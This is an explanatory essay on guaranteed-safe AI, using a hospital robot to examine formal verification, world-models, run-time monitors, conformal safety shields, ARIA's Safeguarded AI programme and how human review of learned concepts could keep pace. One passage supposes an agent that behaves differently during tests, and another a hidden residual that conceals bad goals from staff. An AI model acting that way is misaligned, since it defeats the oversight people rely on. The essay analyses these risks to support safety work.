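The proposal calls for a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least calculate how much of the system's behaviour it hasn't covered. People wouldn't have to read a long proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check it. Specifications at the middle level are vulnerable to grounding failures, because a neural network decides what counts as a `person`.

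For the hospital robot, a proof might establish that it has at most one chance in a million of hitting someone in the next minute. That holds only as far as the world-model is right. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof shows that the robot is safe for n steps in the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose the robot makes ten decisions a second and ε is 1 in 10,000. The guarantee is then 94 per cent for one minute. A 99 per cent guarantee over an eight-hour shift would require the model to be wrong at no more than about one step in 29 million.

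People are the hardest part of the hospital to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a readable, highly accurate model of human behaviour, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without estimating how likely each action is, and proving that the robot is safe in every case. This keeps the model readable but makes the robot very cautious. For example, the robot might roll half a metre during the second it takes to stop, while a person could cover two metres in that time. To be certain of stopping before anyone could reach it, the robot would have to brake whenever someone came within 2.5 metres, so it could never pass anyone in an ordinary corridor.

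The specification can also be wrong. Harm is hard to define, so engineers might use physical contact as a stand-in. A robot that followed half a metre behind a patient with a walking frame could then make her hurry and fall without violating the specification, because it never touched her. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A system that plans better needs a more accurate specification.

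### Can a proof about a model protect people?

Critics doubt that the approach can work outside software. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a system would need far more precise data about its starting conditions than anyone could collect. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander. Engineers had formally checked its software, but their guarantee covered only how the program ran, not the landing on Mars.

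In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly estimates that one kind of proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety, partly because systems restricted in this way couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a detailed defence of the approach, accepts that the proofs are about a model but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody knows the exact starting temperature. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, which means it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that couldn't.

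The defence includes two more proposed protections. In the first, a run-time monitor compares what the robot observes with what the model predicted, and switches to a simpler backup controller if they differ. In the second, the verifier proves only that after the next two steps the backup controller could still bring the robot to safety, rather than proving that the main controller is safe all day. For a hospital robot, the backup might simply brake.

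One critic replied in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that useful overapproximations of this kind aren't feasible, and that a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model being right and the monitor checks whether it is. The first objection is much stronger. The defence against it is convincing for collisions, because speed, distance and temperature have natural limits that engineers can measure. It is much less convincing for a hospital that wants proof that its robot won't frighten a confused patient, because nobody has a sound model of what frightens people.

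### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

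ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025, it cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary leading models would probably have most of the necessary skills soon. The programme also dropped its planned second round of funding for uses that combine software with physical processes. It now focuses on cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

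The reasons were partly political. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, therefore aims to make society more resilient. It still funds theoretical work, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active teams studying world-models and the certification of AI agents. But the plan lists robots that work among people only as a possible future application.

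This is a sensible use of the money, because attacks on software are an urgent problem and code has exact rules. Dickson's main objection is that the physical world doesn't have such rules, so success in cybersecurity would do little to answer it. Such success would still make proofs easier to produce. Ammann expects that, as this happens, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and audit.

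### Acting safely when perception is uncertain

A verified rule is useless if the robot is wrong about what is in front of it. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, allow for such errors by permitting an action only if it is safe in every state that the perception part considers plausible. Their method has three steps:

1. For each state s and action a, a program calculates the risk: the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps of taking a. The action is allowed in s if this risk is no higher than a limit, λ. The resulting list of allowed actions is called a shield.
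2. A method called conformal prediction makes the perception part return a set of possible states instead of one. Engineers show it images it hasn't trained on, for which they know the true state, and adjust how readily it adds states to the set. They stop when the set contains the true state in, for example, 95 per cent of cases.
3. The agent may take only the actions that the shield allows in every state in the set.

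Suppose the hospital robot sees a low shape ahead that could be a linen bag or a crouching patient. The table gives the risk of each action, and λ is 10 per cent.

| State | Drive on | Go round | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linen bag | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Crouching patient | 90% | 15% | 1% |

A robot that trusted its best guess, that the shape is a linen bag, could go round it and expose a patient to a 15 per cent risk. The shield makes the robot stop instead. But if the shape could also be a fire door closing on the robot, stopping is dangerous too, and the shield allows no action. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck. The robot then needs a fallback, such as taking another picture or calling a person.

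The experiments simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the aircraft. The perception component had to distinguish 15 states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings, and the agent could go left, right or straight on. Compared with an ordinary shield, which assumed perfect perception, the new shield generally made the agent less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. When the sets of possible states were meant to contain the true state 95 per cent of the time, the agent also completed more runs in some settings. At 99 per cent and above, the sets grew so large that the agent often got stuck and completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

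The guarantees are still modest. For an agent with perfect perception that never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within m steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^m

The strictest limit in their experiments was λ = 0.1, which over 30 steps guarantees only that the probability of failure is below 96 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would require a λ of about 1 in 3,000. They leave an equivalent guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. The 95 per cent figure is also an average over situations like those in the calibration images, so most of the errors could occur with crouching patients.

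The method would be hard to apply to a rich symbolic layer, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. Fifteen states allow 32,767 sets, which a computer can easily list. Twenty yes-or-no concepts allow about a million states and far too many sets to list, so a program would have to work out the shield for each set as it came up. The sets can also contain only states that someone has listed. If nobody listed a patient lying under a blanket, no set will include that state, however uncertain the perception system is.

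### A second world-model that nobody has read

Even if people have approved the world model in the symbolic layer, the part that chooses actions may have learned a different one. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* makes this a serious possibility for any capable agent.

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and can choose between at least two actions. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can then work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

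|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer does this by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals. For example, the hospital robot might have to choose between making a door open at most k times in 100 pushes and making it open more than k times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice changes when k is about 70, the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes.

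Suppose the robot can handle 101 sub-goals and does at least 90 per cent as well as possible. If a lift arrives within a minute half the time, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the truth. For a fire door that jams once in 100 closings, the error could be up to 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the robot's model could leave out jams. Rare events often matter most for safety, and the theorem doesn't show that a capable agent models them.

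In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The researchers still recovered a model with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem applies to the whole agent, so it doesn't prove that there are two models. If the action part is a search program that uses the readable world-model, the observer will recover that same model. A second, unreadable model becomes a risk when the action part is a trained network. Suppose the approved model predicts that the robot will trap a bed if it enters an occupied lift, but the network has learned that porters usually pull the bed back to make room. The robot keeps entering the lift, and the approved model can't explain why. Correcting an entry in that model might not change the robot's behaviour.

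Engineers could recover a model from the robot's choices and compare it with the approved one. *General agents contain world models* suggests that this could become more useful as agents improve, because the recovered model gets more accurate. But a real hospital would involve so many possible transitions that engineers could check only a sample. An agent that behaved differently during tests would also give them a misleading model. And the paper's theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

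A second result in the same paper suggests a safer design. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world-model, and its choices may reveal nothing about how the world works. Engineers could therefore give all long-term planning to a search program that uses the readable model, and limit trained networks to short tasks such as gripping a box. This would remove the main pressure to learn a second model, though it wouldn't prevent a network from learning one. The system would also lose any advantage a network has over the search program in long-term planning.

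### What a capable system needs

The layer must first be expressive enough to distinguish situations that call for different actions. This takes more than a long list of concepts. In the hospital, the robot's position changes continuously, a lift is on one floor or another, and nurses come and go unpredictably. Engineers usually describe these in different mathematical languages. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to combine such languages, because any single one would limit what people could model.

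A very capable system will also need concepts that people lack, and Byrnes thinks that some of these could take people years to learn. *General agents contain world models* points out that AI systems already make good predictions in fields that people can't yet model. Designers who allow only concepts that already have names rule out much of what would make such a system valuable, but reviewers have to learn any new concepts before they can approve them.

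Some skills can't be described. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot learned to play in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, and engineers approximated it with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this example to show that a simple model can be enough. People can understand a model with three springs, but they can't learn from it how the robot decides to play a particular shot.

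The system must also react quickly. A hospital robot moving at one metre a second has to react to a child within a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve that decision in advance. A shield can help because software does most of the work before the robot moves, but it has to repeat that work whenever the model changes. In the taxiing study, analysing 30 steps took up to 1.5 seconds for a model with only 15 basic states.

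Finally, the system has to keep learning. *General agents contain world models* argues that in places too complex to model in advance, an agent must learn some of what it needs as it works. Byrnes likewise expects an advanced system to expand its world-model continually, so people could never finish reviewing it. Suppose the hospital robot proposes 40 new entries a day and each waits two days for approval. At any time, the robot will be working without 80 things it has learned. If reviewers can review only 30 a day, the backlog will grow by 300 every month.

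### When familiar concepts stop being clear

New situations can also undermine concepts that people approved long ago. Byrnes describes a concept as a web of associations that usually occur together. In an unfamiliar case, only some of them hold, and it is no longer clear whether the concept applies. For example, Byrnes asks whether it would be helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god. The answer depends on what "helpful" means, which ordinary examples don't settle.

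The hospital's concepts have the same weakness. A manager who approves `do_not_disturb(p1)` is thinking of a patient who wants to sleep. She hasn't decided what the robot should do if it hears that patient choking. The entry is accurate, but the robot may still do the wrong thing by following it. The symbol's meaning was clear enough until something new happened, unlike in a grounding failure, where the symbol had the wrong meaning all along.

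More capable systems will probably face this problem more often, because they can find plans that nobody has considered. Byrnes thinks that people need a principled way for an AI to refine its concepts, but admits to having no great ideas for one. A robot could stop and ask whenever a situation has some of a concept's usual associations but not others. That would work for most deliveries but not when a patient is choking, and the robot would have to recognise that the situation is unusual.

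### Which guarantee to give up

Designers can meet many of these needs by relaxing the layer, but each compromise weakens a particular safety condition.

| Compromise | What the system gains | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Add a residual | Information that the concepts don't cover, and usually better performance | Assurance that the layer shows everything behind an action, and that a correction will work |
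| Allow unlabelled concepts | Ideas that people have no words for | The ability to check whether perception is right, or to know what they are approving |
| Approve entries after use | Learning without delays | The chance to stop a bad entry before it causes harm |

Each of these compromises makes bad goals harder to detect, though none directly changes the system's goals. If something in the residual makes the robot hurry patients, staff won't find the plan in the layer.

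An outside check can limit the damage. Engineers could let the robot plan with a residual and unlabelled concepts, then add a shield that uses only approved concepts to reject unsafe actions. This shield would resemble the path check in Waymo's cars and have the same blind spots.

The hospital could require approval only for new entries that allow the robot to do more, and let it act at once on entries that make it more cautious. The robot could then avoid corridor 5 as soon as it found wet paint there, but if it found that the door to ward 6 opens, it would have to wait for the ward manager's approval before acting on that. This rule would keep much of the benefit of fast learning, although the robot would sometimes avoid a corridor for no good reason until someone corrected the entry. Caution can also be dangerous. If the robot wrongly records every exit as closed during a fire, it may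 stop in a doorway that patients need to use.
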